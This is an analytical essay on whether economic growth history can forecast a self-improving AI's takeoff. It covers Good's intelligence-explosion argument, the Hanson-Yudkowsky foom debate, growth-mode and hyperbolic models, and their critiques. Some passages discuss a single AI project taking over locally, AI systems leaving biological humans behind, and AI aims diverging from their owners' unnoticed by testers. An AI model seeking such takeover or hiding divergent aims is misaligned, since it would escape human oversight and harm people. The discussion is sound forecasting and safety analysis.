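# Can economic growth and human institutions predict how a self-improving AI will behave?

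## What the analogies are asked to predict

A self-improving AI does the research and engineering that make it, or its successor, more capable. If it worked well enough, each improvement could help produce the next, and AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject call this transition the takeoff. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task.

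Forecasters have no record of a complete AI takeoff to work from. The economist Robin Hanson therefore looks to the nearest historical precedents: earlier jumps in economic growth, and the firms, markets and laws that already constrain powerful people and organizations. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that a self-improving AI would change the causes that produced those patterns. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out their arguments at length. "Foom" refers to a takeoff so fast and local that one small project overtakes the rest of the world.

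AI already does part of the work of AI research. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks in 2026 studying the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times and reports that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the speed-up to AI. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

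### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The idea that such a process could run away is older than the AI industry. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing during the Second World War, put it on paper several times. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, expected an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design a better one. Good (1962) imagined educating a machine, teaching it its own construction and asking it for a larger and far more economical design. The version that people usually quote appeared in 1965, and its reasoning is short:

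1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine would be a better designer too, and the process would repeat.
5. Machine intelligence would then leave human intelligence far behind.

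Good called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. People often leave out that condition when they quote the line, but flyingpenguin's blog post *Good 1964* includes it.

The first three steps are hard to fault because they follow mostly from the definition. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which includes no timescale. Suppose that every generation of machine is twice as capable as the last, and that the first takes a year to design its successor. If each later generation needs half as long as the one before, the total time is 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never reaches two years. If each generation needs a full year, capability doubles annually, which is fast but steady. If the problem gets harder, so that each generation needs twice as long as the one before, ten generations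 take 1,023 years. Good's premises are compatible with all three schedules. A forecaster needs evidence about how quickly research leads to further research to choose between them, and Hanson and others look for it in economics.

### Output, growth rates and doubling times

Economists measure the size of an economy by its output, usually gross domestic product (GDP), which is the total value added by producing goods and services in a year. Our World in Data's *Global GDP over the long run* covers the years 1 to 2025 and adjusts for inflation and for differences in living costs between countries. The early figures are rough reconstructions.

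The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises in a year. When the rate stays constant, output doubles at regular intervals, and the length of that interval, the doubling time, follows from the rate:

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years (0.693 ÷ 0.0296). At 5%, it doubles in about 14 (0.693 ÷ 0.0488). Dividing 70 by the percentage gives nearly the same answers. Over a century, 3% growth multiplies output by 19 and 5% growth multiplies it by more than 130. The world economy is growing at close to the lower rate, with the International Monetary Fund forecasting 3.1% for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

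Hanson uses doubling times because they make it easy to compare eras that grow at very different rates. He projects a doubling time of a week to a month for the next era of growth. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

Constant percentage growth of this kind is exponential, which is slower than many accounts of an intelligence explosion require. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing by 2% a year needs almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years needs twenty. Most authors who model an explosion therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. Good's loop grows this way if each generation takes half as long as the one before. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom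 that Thorstad cites, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18.

A curve like that can fit the past well and still predict the future badly. World population grew exponentially, perhaps even hyperbolically, for much of the twentieth century. In a famous 1960 model, hyperbolic growth led to an infinite population in 2026, but actual growth slowed. Thorstad concludes that anyone who predicts an explosion must show that rapid growth has begun and that it will last through many orders of magnitude. That seems right, and it applies as much to projections from economic history as to those from Good's argument.

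### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote for the same blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He worked on what he called Friendly AI, which roughly means AI whose goals are good for people.

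The main exchange began on 12 November with Hanson's post about an imaginary company, "UberTool". The company owns a set of tools useful for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a company had even a tiny chance of succeeding. Over the following weeks the two men, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, argued about whether an AI project would be different.

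On 18 November Hanson listed what the two of them seemed to agree on:

- Machine intelligence would be a development of almost unprecedented impact and risk, and people should think about it now.
- Programmers might write it directly, from a few big insights and many small ones, or might get it by emulation, which means running a copy of a real human brain as software.
- It would more likely than not arrive within a century, although progress up to 2008 did not strongly suggest the next few decades.
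- Many people say silly things on the subject, and it is better to ignore them than to try to believe the opposite.
- Mathematics and deep insights, especially about probability, can be powerful compared with trend fitting and crude analogies.
- Long-term historical trends are suggestive of future events, but not strongly so.
- Some people should be working out how to create friendly machine intelligence.

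Yudkowsky's printed reply disputed none of this and only disclaimed credit for the idea of an intelligence explosion, which belonged to Good. The list helps correct the simple picture of Hanson as a believer in historical curves and Yudkowsky as someone who ignores them. Hanson had granted from the outset that trends are weak evidence. The two disagreed about what to rely on when all the evidence is weak, and Hanson preferred concepts that economists had already tested on many cases of growth to ones that Yudkowsky had worked out alone.

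Hanson and Yudkowsky differed modestly over the route to advanced AI. Hanson expected brain emulation to come first, in perhaps two to six decades, and Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI. The leading systems of 2026 are not copies of brains, but "hand-coded" describes them poorly because they learn from data. The two disagreed much more about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it at less than 1% and believed Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. That gap still leaves a lot of common ground about what to do, and Hanson later said that somebody ought to be working on the possibility.

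Hanson and Yudkowsky met again on 29 June 2011 for a live debate at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. By Hanson's recollection, the motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the future world than the first movers in farming and industry had. Yudkowsky argued for it and Hanson against. The audience favored the motion by 45 to 40 before the debate and opposed it by 33 to 32 afterwards, though the moderator called the tally "highly unscientific". Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the clearest effect was to make people less sure. Hanson put quotation marks around his claim to have won and added that contrarians usually win such debates.

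### Speed, concentration and treatment

The Jane Street motion was about shares, not how fast the world would change or whether the change would be good for anybody. Arguments about self-improving AI often confuse these three questions, so that a point about one seems to count for all. The questions need to be separated before any analogy can be judged.

The first question is how quickly AI capability, or the economy's output, will grow. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed less about this than their reputations suggest. Hanson thought it quite likely that machine intelligence would make the world economy grow much faster. Near the end of their 2011 debate, in the transcript they reprint, he said, "The issue is, how local will it be?" Capability and output are also different quantities. Hanson pointed out that decades of fast computers had not greatly changed the economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky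 replied that those computers had been running spreadsheets, not anything like the algorithm in a human head. Whichever of them was right, a machine can get much better at a task long before world output reflects it.

Concentration is the question of whether growth is spread across many projects or gathered in one. In 2011, Yudkowsky distinguished "Does that potential exist?" from "Is that potential centralized?" Figures for total output cannot answer the second question. Suppose a hundred firms each produce one unit a year, and total output then doubles to 200. Every firm might now produce two units, or ninety-nine might still produce one each while the last produces 101. The growth rate and doubling time are the same in both cases. Real economies also differ in how widely growth is shared, though the differences are less extreme. Most of the income gains in the United States went to the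 richest, while other countries shared growth widely, according to Our World in Data's *Which countries achieved economic growth?*. Predicting who would control the output of an AI economy requires other evidence, such as how far the first farmers or the first industrial regions pulled ahead of their neighbors and how quickly the neighbors could copy them.

A member of the Jane Street audience asked whether a quick passage from a tenth of human ability to ten times human ability would make a local takeover more likely. Both debaters agreed that it would, with Hanson's qualification that all other speeds stayed the same. In a boom, they would not. A project that took a year to make the jump would gain substantially on a world that grew by 3% in that time, but it might gain nothing on a world that doubled every month and so grew 4,096-fold. The likelihood of a takeover therefore depends on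 how fast a project improves relative to everybody else, which a measurement of AI-assisted research inside a single company, such as METR's at Anthropic, cannot establish by itself.

People also use the analogies to predict how the strong will treat the weak. In a November 2008 post on what determines how far the winner of a technological race gets ahead, Hanson at first used "unfriendly" for an innovation that let one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still be friendly, if it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do, and Hanson reworded the sentence. Good had already separated the question of how powerful machines would become from how they would treat people in 1959. He wrote that the explosion would come in any case, and that whether it led to utopia or to extermination would depend on how the machines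 handled it, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

The separation also weakens reassuring forecasts. If Hanson is right, no single project will pull ahead, and thousands of AI firms will trade with one another and copy one another's inventions. Yudkowsky observed in closing the 2011 debate that this could still leave one group behind, "the ones with the biological brains that couldn't be upgraded at all". When farming and industry spread, the latecomers who copied them had the same kind of brain as the pioneers. The history of humans sharing gains with one another is therefore some evidence that AI projects would do the same among themselves, but much weaker evidence that they would share gains with people.

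## Hunting, farming and industry as a guide to the next era of growth

Hanson expects growth to jump because of a statistical pattern in past growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he tested whether a few eras, each with its own steady growth rate, could reproduce estimates of world output over two million years. He calls such an era a growth mode and counts three so far: hunting, farming and industry. Each grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. If a fourth mode follows with a similar speed-up, the world economy will double in weeks. The forecast covers only how fast the whole economy would grow, not who would control it.

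### Output before anyone measured it

Hanson had 54 data points by the time he revised the paper in May 2000. Economic historians have estimates of world output for only the last century or two. For earlier dates they have population estimates, which get rougher the further back they go.

To turn population into output, Hanson relied on a series that the economic historian Brad De Long built in 1998. The economist David Roodman, who later built a rival model, examines De Long's method in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) and describes its argument as Malthusian. When people live near subsistence, extra income keeps more of them alive, so rising income per person should go with faster population growth. De Long found that, from the early nineteenth century to about the Second World War, an extra percentage point of population growth went with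 about $1,165 more income per person. He then used this relationship to estimate income per person at ancient dates from the population growth rate, and multiplied by population to get output.

Roodman doubts that the step is legitimate, because it applies a relationship from the period when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions to the millennia when those conditions held. The one available check compares De Long's results with later figures from Angus Maddison, whose estimates most economists use. De Long's method shows income per person rising from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's figures show a slight fall, from $467 to $453.

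Population figures for the period before 10,000 BC are close to guesswork. De Long used Edward Deevey's numbers from 1960. Hanson dismissed them as "forty year old speculations" and substituted two newer estimates: about 10,000 people in 2 million BC and about half a million around 750,000 BC. Roodman found problems with both. The first comes from genetic evidence about the breeding population from which living people descend, which may have been much smaller than the total population. The second seems to contain an arithmetic error. The assumed inhabited area and population density multiply to 9.65 million people, not half a million. That is more than the usual estimate of about four million for the end of the hunting era.

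Hanson's growth rate for hunters does not depend much on this choice. Deevey's estimates rise from 125,000 people in 1 million BC to 3.34 million in 25,000 BC, a doubling about every 206,000 years. Hanson's fit gives a doubling time of 224,000 years. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both sets of numbers are guesses.

### Two ways of joining the eras

Hanson's first model adds several exponential curves together:

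output(t) = A₁·2^(t/T₁) + A₂·2^(t/T₂) + A₃·2^(t/T₃) + A₄·2^(t/T₄)

Each term starts at some size A and doubles every T years. A fast-growing term that starts tiny makes no visible difference for a long time, then quickly outgrows everything else. Taken literally, the formula implies that farming and industry already existed among the first hunters, in amounts too small to notice.

Hanson chose the sizes and doubling times of the terms to minimize the squared error in the logarithm of output. Four terms gave an average error of 1.8%, and three gave a visibly much worse fit. The extra term has a doubling time of 58 years and takes over in 1730, but it corresponds to no era that historians recognize. Hanson suspected that it only smoothed the change from farming to industry, which a plain sum makes too abrupt.

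So he tried a second model, with a formula that economists use for inputs that can partly replace one another. They call it a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, function:

C(x, y, a) = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

The formula raises the old mode's term x and the new mode's term y to the power a, adds the results, and takes the a-th root. When a is 1, this is ordinary addition. When a is very large, the result is whichever term is bigger, so the economy switches abruptly from one mode to the other. As a shrinks toward zero, the changeover gets slower. Hanson interprets a value above 1 as a new mode that mostly replaces the old one, and a value below 1 as two modes that help each other.

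He applied the formula twice, first to join farming to hunting and then to join industry to the result. The best fit had a power of 2.4 for farming and 0.094 for industry. These values make some historical sense, because farmers and hunters competed for the same land and labor, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

Those two powers imply very different transitions. In a CES combination, the overall growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, and the weight on the new mode is yᵃ ÷ (xᵃ + yᵃ), where x and y are the old and new modes' terms and a is the power. With a power of 2.4, growth had moved 84% of the way to the farming rate once farming's term was twice hunting's. With a power of 0.094, growth would have moved only about two-thirds of the way to the industry rate even when industry's term was a thousand times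 farming's.

| Mode | Sum of four exponentials: doubling time | Takes over | CES combination: doubling time | Takes over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | (none) | (none) |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Hanson preferred the CES model, which had an average error of 1.7%. It has as many adjustable numbers as the four-term sum, and its total squared error was 8.5% smaller. Both models fit far better than the best hyperbolic curve, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

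An 8.5% improvement is a weak reason for choosing between the two models, and the choice matters a lot. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when Hanson wrote. The four-term sum treats 15 years as industry's true doubling time. In the CES model, the true doubling time is 6.3 years, and growth was slower than that because the world was still only partway through a very slow industrial transition, in which the new mode would not overtake the old until 2020.

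### The calculation behind "weeks, not years"

Hanson's forecast assumes that the next speed-up will resemble earlier ones. In the CES model, the economy grew about 246 times as fast under farming as under hunting (doubling every 909 years instead of every 224,000), and about 144 times as fast under industry as under farming (every 6.3 years instead of every 909). His third precedent is the growth of animal brains before humans. The fossil record suggests that the largest animal brain doubled in size about every 34 million years over the last 550 million, and the hunting economy grew about 152 times as fast as that. Hanson conceded that brain size is not economic output, but he included it because a human-like economy could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

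A doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing it by each past speed-up gives the next doubling time:

- 329 ÷ 246 = 1.3 weeks
- 329 ÷ 152 = a little over 2 weeks
- 329 ÷ 144 = 2.3 weeks

Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate". The other model's estimate is much less precise. It starts from a doubling time of 15 years, its earlier speed-ups are much less alike, and it gives a next doubling time of 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years. The slow end of that range comes from the unexplained 58-year mode, which splits the jump from farming to industry into a 15-fold step and a 4-fold one. Two models that fit the same 54 data points about equally well therefore give estimates of the next doubling time ranging from about two weeks to four years.

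The narrow range would be unreliable even if the CES model were correct. Hanson assumes that every speed-up is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. If so, a fourth draw is equally likely to take any rank among the four, so it has a one in two chance of falling outside the range of the first three. Without the brains, whose inclusion is hardest to justify, only two draws remain, and the next has a two in three chance of falling outside their range.

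Hanson estimated the date in a similar way, by assuming that industry would last for as many doublings of output as an earlier mode had. In the CES model, the two earlier human eras give 1976 and 1996, and brain growth gives 2072. In the four-term sum, the dates are 1963, 2032 and 2066, with 2162 from brain growth. A variant of the CES calculation, which counts only the growth in each mode's own term while it was dominant, gives 2067, 2075 and 2120. Three of these ten dates had already passed when he published them, and the other seven range from 2032 to 2162.

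Hanson also tested both models by refitting them to data up to 1900 and forecasting output in 2000. The four-term sum forecast 35-fold growth over the century and the CES model 22-fold, compared with 37-fold in De Long's series. The CES model fell short mainly because it placed the industrial takeover in about 2060 rather than 2020. Its estimate of the underlying doubling time was almost exactly right, at 6.4 years compared with 6.3 from the full series. He concluded that such models predict growth rates better than dates.

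That is a fair reading, but the test also favored the model with the vaguer forecast over the one that produced the famous forecast of "weeks". The 37-fold rise is also partly an assumption. De Long believed that standard statistics miss much of the benefit of new and better goods, so, as Roodman points out, he built an extra quadrupling into growth between 1800 and 2000. If that adjustment is spread evenly, it doubles twentieth-century growth, and without it output rose about 18-fold.

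### How the forecast has changed since 1998

In June 1998, Hanson gave two different dates for the move to a fast mode of growth. His journal article *Is a singularity just around the corner?* put it "roughly another century and a half" away. On 5 June he told a mailing list, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, that it might come within 50 years or so and bring a doubling time of between one month and four years. In March 2000 he announced the revised paper under the heading *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, writing that he now basically predicted a "singularity" in the next century. The May revision says that such a transition may come within the century, with a doubling time in weeks. The abstract of another version says that the data "weakly" suggest a doubling time of days.

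The best-known statement of the argument is Hanson's 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, in which he used rounder numbers than before. He wrote that past transitions had multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250, so an economy that doubles every 15 years would come to double every week to every month. But 15 years divided by 250 is about three weeks, and divided by 60 it is three months. Starting from the CES model's 6.3 years instead gives roughly a week to a month. On timing, he noted that output had doubled nine times under hunting, seven under farming and already ten under industry, which made a transition look "overdue", while comparison with the sixteen doublings of brain size suggested about 2075.

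In the article's second sentence, Hanson writes that he expects our grandchildren's economy to follow a discontinuity more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He complained on his blog that this was too bold, and that his last draft had said only that their economy "may" follow one just as dramatic.

By 2023 he had loosened both parts of the forecast. He wrote that the transition would probably come sometime in the next few centuries if past trends continued, and that the economy might then double every few months or faster. A few months is closer to what a 15-year doubling time and a 60-fold speed-up imply. Over 25 years he kept the central claim that growth will speed up by a factor of about a hundred, but he changed the expected date from 150 years away to 50 years away, then to within a century, then to possibly overdue, and finally to sometime in the next few centuries.

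The growth curves don't identify what would cause the next jump, so Hanson makes a separate argument for machine intelligence. Improving one small sector cannot transform total output, and in rich countries farming, mining, energy and construction are all small. Even manufacturing accounted for less than a tenth of American output in 2008. Wages made up about two-thirds of income, so a machine that could do most human work would affect nearly everything. Factories could also make such machines much faster than people can raise and educate new workers.

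In 2023 Hanson also estimated that the transition itself would take roughly a decade. He based this on earlier transitions, each of which took much less time than the old economy needed to double. Farming took over in a few millennia, whereas the hunting economy had doubled every quarter of a million years. Industry took over in a few centuries, whereas the farming economy had doubled every nine hundred years. The economy now doubles every 15 years, so a similar proportion gives a decade or less. Hanson added that another transition, to a still faster mode of growth, might follow within a year or two.

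He therefore argued that a decade looks like plenty of time for ordinary software testing to reveal that an AI system's aims have diverged from its owners'. But the change would be uneven over the decade. In the 2000 paper's illustration, the first noticeable sign is a growth rate 6% higher than usual, such as 3.2% instead of 3%, which economists would have trouble telling from a good year. Within six years of that sign, the economy grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. In the 2008 article, output is doubling annually three years after the first clear departure from normal, and it grows perhaps a million-fold in the next two years. If growth followed this pattern, testers would spend most of their decade examining systems from before the period of fastest growth.

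### One accelerating curve

All of this takes for granted that growth came in steps. The main rival description has no steps, only a growth rate that rises as the economy gets bigger. Roodman gave it its most careful statistical treatment, working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In simplified form, the equation is:

growth rate = s·Yᴮ + δ + a random shock

Here Y is world output, s reflects how much of it people reinvest and how productively, and δ, which is usually negative, accounts for things that wear out or that people forget. B matters most. If it is zero, the growth rate is constant on average, and if it is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. Economists say this might happen because more people with more resources have more ideas, and everyone can use the same idea at once.

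Using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by about 1.46 (2 to the power 0.55), so each doubling takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The intervals shrink as they do in the fastest version of Good's loop, and their sum is finite. The median date at which simulated output becomes infinite is 2047. Starting from the output of 2019, the probability that simulated output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10⁶⁹.

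Roodman takes the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the equation leaves something out, perhaps the finite supply of natural resources. When he added resources that economic activity uses up, a simulated economy accelerated as before and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth make it look. In support, he points out that output grows steadily in the standard growth model only because the economist assumes that some input, such as population or technology, grows at a steady rate of its own. If output feeds back into every input, as it must over thousands of years, growth tends to accelerate or die away.

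The date of 2047 is fairly robust to errors in the ancient data. When Roodman reduced every figure by its estimated uncertainty, which cut the earliest ones by more than half, the median moved to 2050. Raising the figures in the same way gave 2043. The date is less robust to new data. When he stopped the series in 2000, the median was 2031, so adding the next nineteen years of data delayed the projected explosion by sixteen years. De Long's figures, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022.

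Roodman also tested the smooth curve against the steps, and it performed poorly. When he fitted it to the data up to 1700, it gave only about a one in ten chance of output as high as that reached in 1820. Output in 1870 and 1913 was even higher relative to the curve's predictions. Since 1960 the errors have gone the other way, as growth has repeatedly fallen short of the acceleration the curve predicted. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the industrial revolution fits the smooth trend almost perfectly, but bases this on what it describes as a very crude analysis.

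### Steps, curves and bad data

The two descriptions differ more about history than about the future. In a comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman granted that growth may well accelerate in episodes and that all the episodes may be over. But he pointed out that Hanson's steps, if they continue, also lead to a singularity. An economy that doubles every two weeks would go through another era's worth of doublings in a few months, then jump again to a doubling time of hours. The choice of description does affect how much warning people would get. On a smooth curve, annual growth would climb through 5% and 10% before becoming extraordinary, while with steps it could remain ordinary until shortly before the change.

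In the post that Roodman was commenting on, *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) disputes the evidence behind both descriptions. He examined several sets of estimates of premodern growth, including some from archaeology, and concluded that most are extremely unreliable. The population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC in a classic 1993 paper by the economist Michael Kremer seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. De Long took his figures for those millennia from Kremer, and Hanson took his from De Long, so the farming era's 909-year doubling time depends on the same source.

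Garfinkel disputed the claim that growth had been speeding up all along, in proportion to the size of the economy. Using population data up to 1700, he could not statistically distinguish accelerating growth from a constant rate. His estimate of the exponent that Roodman calls B ranged from about −0.2 to 0.5. He thought it at least as likely that the growth rate rose once, in the centuries around the industrial revolution. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B equals 1, the value Kremer had found, even though any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion. The top of Garfinkel's range is close to Roodman's own estimate of 0.55. The premodern data are not enough to settle whether growth was accelerating all along.

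Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, showed in reply to Garfinkel that the evidence for a speed-up in growth during the farming era can depend on a single population estimate. Suppose the population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 0, which nobody believes, so growth must have sped up during the farming era. But if the standard estimate for the year 0 is too low, and the population only doubled between 0 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase. That is quite believable, so the calculation no longer provides evidence of a speed-up.

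Christiano accepted that the data were poor but still favored the smooth curve. Hanson's CES model has eight adjustable numbers (three starting sizes, three doubling times and two powers) and Roodman's has four, so Hanson's ought to fit better even if it is wrong. Growth since 1500, when the data are least bad, looks to him more like continuous acceleration than like three exponentials. And the idea that history contains distinct revolutions comes from the same kind of guesswork as the population figures.

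Garfinkel answered that the eras differ in more than their growth rates. Foragers on the move cannot accumulate much capital. Farming societies depended on muscle, wood and wind for energy, and had almost no organized research. It would not be surprising if each way of life had its own maximum growth rate. Christiano agreed about the first transition, which has a simple mechanism that resembles Hanson's first model. Total food is the food people find plus the food they grow, and if only the food they grow keeps increasing, growth in the total will speed up when that part becomes large. Christiano thought that historians have too many explanations for the industrial revolution, and that seven separate causes would produce a sudden change only if something made them all arrive together.

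This leaves the step model with one transition that has both a plausible mechanism and a large effect, and a second that was certainly large but may have been either a step or the steep part of a curve. Roodman also objected that Hanson reported how closely his curves fit but didn't specify how the errors should behave if the model were true, so we can't tell how improbable the data would be under it. Small average errors are weak evidence by themselves when a model has eight adjustable numbers.

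### Growth since 2000

Both models made predictions specific enough to test against growth in the years since. By Roodman's figures, world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Growth has since slowed, and at the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund forecast for 2026, the next doubling would take 23 years.

Roodman's curve fits recent growth worst. If B is 0.55 and output becomes infinite in 2047, the equation without random shocks predicts growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019 and nearly 9% in 2026, which is about three times the actual rate.

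Hanson's preferred model also fails to match recent growth. In that model, industry's term equals farming's in 2020, so growth that year should be halfway between the two modes' rates, which is 5.7%, and a little higher in 2026. About 0.7 percentage points of this come from De Long's allowance for better goods, which official statistics would mostly not record, but the remaining 5% is still well above actual growth. The four-term sum, with its steady 15-year doubling time, is closer at 4.7%, or about 4% after the same correction. The calculation that produced a next doubling time of one to three weeks therefore starts from an industrial growth rate that the world has shown no sign of approaching. Starting from the observed doubling time of 19 to 23 years, the same speed-ups give a next doubling time of four to eight weeks.

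There are also reasons to think the slowdown is more than a few bad years. According to Open Philanthropy, world population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, which removes one of the main causes of past acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that, across countries and periods, productivity tends to rise by similar absolute amounts each year rather than by similar percentages. If that continues, percentage growth in productivity will keep falling, and neither an exponential nor an accelerating curve describes the present well.

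The slowdown counts against gradual acceleration much more than against a sudden new mode. In Hanson's models, a new mode can grow at full speed for years inside the old economy while it is still too small to affect the total. In 1750, for example, the number of scientific journals was already doubling about every 15 years, while world output took about a century to double. The way to find the next mode is therefore to look for a small activity that grows at the new rate. In 2000, Hanson pointed to computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years. But he also observed that many activities outgrow the economy for a while, and that nearly all slow down once the size of the economy limits them. The growth record contains at most two exceptions in human history. Whether AI becomes another depends on causes that a curve fitted to past output does not include.

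## Whether a past pattern survives a change in its causes

Yudkowsky doubted that a pattern in past growth could reveal much about a process with new causes. This was his main objection to Hanson's growth series, and it would apply even if every population figure in the series were exact. The two argued about it on their blog from 18 to 20 November 2008. In an earlier conversation in Oxford, Hanson had suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. The suggestion surprised Yudkowsky because it had never occurred to him that his ideas about intelligence should produce numbers.

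He had once made numerical forecasts by projecting when computers would match the processing power of a human brain. He stopped when he realized that the hardware an AI needs depends on its design. A program that doesn't copy the brain's methods could need a very different amount of processing power, and cleverer designers could build one that needs less.

In his post of 18 November he sorted forecasting problems into three kinds:

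- Some problems have parts that people can each predict precisely. Engineers can calculate the path of the first moon rocket before anyone launches it, even though nothing like it has flown before.
- Others come from a large stock of cases with similar causes, in which people tend to be too optimistic and unforeseen trouble is common. Here Yudkowsky recommended the outside view: look at how similar cases turned out and expect about the same, without adjusting for all the reasons why this one will go better. The set of cases that a forecaster counts as similar is the reference class.
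- The rest are new in their causes. Yudkowsky thought that the outside view fails on these, because people end up arguing about which past cases are similar. The best they can do is take what he called the weak inside view, which means tracing causes and effects, and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where the considerations fall heavily on one side.

Installing a new kitchen is a typical case for the outside view, which bases a forecast on similar past cases. If the owner expects the work to take a month, but the neighbors' kitchens all took three to six, three to six months is the better forecast, however much the owner knows about this particular kitchen. The dispute was over whether a self-improving AI is another case of accelerating growth or something with new causes.

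### Moore's law with faster engineers

Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The trend had held for decades, and in 2008 he wouldn't have bet against anyone who extended it to 2015. But the inventor Ray Kurzweil extended his graphs of computing power well past the point at which $1,000 would buy a billion times the power of a human brain. By then, superintelligent machines would presumably be designing the chips. Human engineers, whose brains all ran at the same speed, had produced every data point on the graph. Yudkowsky argued that progress ought to speed up if minds that think a million times faster take over the work.

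How much chip development would speed up depends on how much of it is thinking. If it were all thinking, and thinking became a million times faster, the doubling time would fall from two years to about a minute. But chipmakers also have to build factories and run experiments. If thinking takes up 90% of the two years and everything else takes as long as before, the doubling time would fall only to about ten weeks, a tenfold speed-up.

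Yudkowsky's conclusion holds in both cases, because he claimed only that progress would be faster. He said he could not predict even something as simple as a halving of the doubling time, and that computing might shoot up to the limits of physics and stop there. Such a modest claim is hard to refute, but it is less useful against Hanson, who also expected growth to speed up, by about a hundredfold. Foom requires a particularly large and local acceleration, and the weak inside view doesn't show how large the acceleration would be.

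Yudkowsky also asked why the past transitions had happened, why they had resembled one another, and whether the same causes were still at work. Without answers, he thought, Hanson's projection was an interesting guess that could easily fail. House prices had risen for a long time and then fallen, even without a great change in what drives them. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the next speed-up were much larger or smaller than the series implied.

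Hanson wrote that it would be "only one or two bits of surprise" if the series did not continue roughly as before, which is about as surprising as guessing one or two coin tosses correctly. He therefore gave the series a 50% to 75% chance of continuing. That is generous for a pattern based on three speed-ups, one of them in the size of animal brains, but far more cautious than the "remarkably precise estimate" in his paper.

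Yudkowsky's case had a gap too. He recommended causal reasoning over extrapolation when the two disagreed about something new. But he wondered how often it had done better in such cases, and he couldn't think of a historical example.

### The hammer and the choice of comparison

Hanson replied the next day, in a post called "Abstraction, Not Analogy", that Yudkowsky had drawn the wrong contrast. He argued that all reasoning uses abstractions, and that which details an abstraction should keep depends on its purpose. His example was a hammer. To calculate how much energy it delivers, you need its length, the mass of its head and how much energy goes into the recoil. Its volume and mass determine how hard it is to carry, and its texture and color determine how it would look on a wall. Comparing it to a mask with a similar texture would be superficial for someone packing a tool kit but useful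 for someone decorating a room.

Hanson argued that AI's novelty did not by itself prevent people from using the past to predict it. Every event differs in its details from everything before it, and people use abstractions to learn about one thing from another. He described Yudkowsky's scenario in economic terms as a sudden acceleration in growth, caused by a stronger feedback loop in a mostly self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge. Thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for understanding such systems. He claimed that, in those terms, the arrival of humans, farming and industry was relevantly similar to the creation of machine minds.

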